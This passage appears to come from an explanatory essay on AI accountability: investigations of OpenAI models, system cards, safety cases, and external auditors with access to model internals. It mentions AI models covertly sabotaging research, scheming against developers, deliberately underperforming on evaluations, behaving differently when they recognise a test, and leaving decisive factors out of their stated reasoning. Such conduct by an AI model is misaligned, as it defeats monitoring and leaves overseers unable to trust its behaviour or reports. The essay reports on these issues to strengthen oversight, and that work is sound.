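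OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the public report. It allowed METR to quote thirty passages from the chains of thought, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report to OpenAI. METR paraphrased others, and it states that the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting decisions.

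Commenters on the forum LessWrong thought the investigation was too small and too narrow. The agreement limited it to seven questions and a short period, and left out how the behaviour had arisen in training. One commenter argued that nobody should call the investigation independent when OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite METR back. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice brought the investigators back to give them more data. The criticism resembles Bordt and colleagues' complaint about banks choosing their own explanations, although OpenAI controlled the records and the questions rather than the method. Even so, METR's conclusion about the motive is more credible than a company's unsupported account, because it contradicted what OpenAI had first reported and OpenAI let it stand.

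### From system cards to safety cases

Developers' findings usually reach the public through a system card, a report published with a new model. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it for dangerous abilities and dishonest behaviour, and the results. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. Later cards also included evidence about reasoning and internal computations. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described what happened when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking scored the model's ability to control its chain of thought, which was 0.3 per cent for long chains.

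California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now makes some of this reporting mandatory, requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish certain information when they release one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company's practices fit this act and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. But the developer still chooses most of the tests, runs them and writes the report. A reader may learn that a model behaved dishonestly in a small percentage of tests without learning why the company considered that percentage acceptable.

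*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or release.

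For example, a developer might claim that its agents will not secretly sabotage its research. It could argue that monitoring software would notice an attempt, since an agent would have to plan the sabotage in its chain of thought. With these steps stated, a critic could dispute the last one by citing the hint experiments, and the developer might reply that sabotage takes more planning than following a hint. If a system card listed only how often the monitor had succeeded, the critic would have fewer specific claims to dispute.

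OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody designed.

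The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, several of which protect the value of explanations as evidence. Automated graders should not see the chain of thought, because a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to write it regardless of what it then does. Developers should store transcripts so that no person or AI agent can alter them later, and track how often a model recognises that it is being tested. The guidelines cover only training, so a company could follow all of them and still have no safety case for releasing the model.

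The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that full implementation would be a great advance on current practice, though perhaps not enough. By 18 November 2026, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. These reviews are internal, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A safety case does little for public accountability until someone outside the company can challenge it.

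### Auditors inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside audits. Illinois has gone further by passing a law on audits of AI developers.

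METR and Redwood had tried such an arrangement at OpenAI that summer, with one researcher each. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed those that affected the safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

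On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
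| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training |
| Goodfire | Models' internal computations during training, to help with debugging and alignment |

The assessors can see unreleased models, source code and training data, and can talk to staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. They have much more access than the unsuccessful team had in the 2025 auditing experiment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the access is less than Altman promised.

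The publication terms are better than they were in the summer. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. However, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learns only from talking to employees. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

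Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro, although Goodfire will also publish findings. The same study of a model's internals can therefore help an engineer find a fault and give an outsider evidence about the company. These two uses are somewhat in tension, because a company under legal pressure may be less willing to let outsiders watch it debug. California sued OpenAI in the same week as ITPro's report, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

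Auditors do not always need an explanation of the model. They can check whether a monitoring system records every action by reading its code and trying to bypass the system. Bordt and colleagues preferred direct testing for credit models too, which is sensible when the auditor can list the relevant cases, such as pairs of applicants who differ only in sex.

Behavioural testing works less well for agents, which may meet situations that no auditor thought of and may behave differently during a test. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI reported that a new training method reduced covert actions by its o3 model from 13 to 0.4 per cent of tests. This result is hard to interpret from behaviour alone, because the models may also have become better at recognising tests. OpenAI acknowledged that its results depended on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

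METR faced the same problem when it evaluated GPT-5 before the model's release. A low score could mean the model lacked an ability or was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI review of the model's reasoning helped show that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading, so part of its evidence came from the model's developer.

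For audits of this kind, explanations are most useful for suggesting what to test. When "Fictional" appears in the J-lens, the model may be behaving well only because it recognises a test, so the auditor has a reason to remove that internal sign and run the test again. Reading the J-lens and removing the sign both require access to the model's internals. If an audit law or an accord lets the developer restrict auditors to prompts and answers, the auditors can report what a model did in their tests but will have trouble finding out why.

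OpenAI has since proposed making readable reasoning a condition for further progress. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that the company wants all developers to show their safeguards work before their models pass agreed limits, and wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not proposed a threshold or a way to pass the check. Setting a threshold will be hard because a model could score well on control of its chain of thought, as DeepSeek R1 did, and still leave out the hint that decided its answer.
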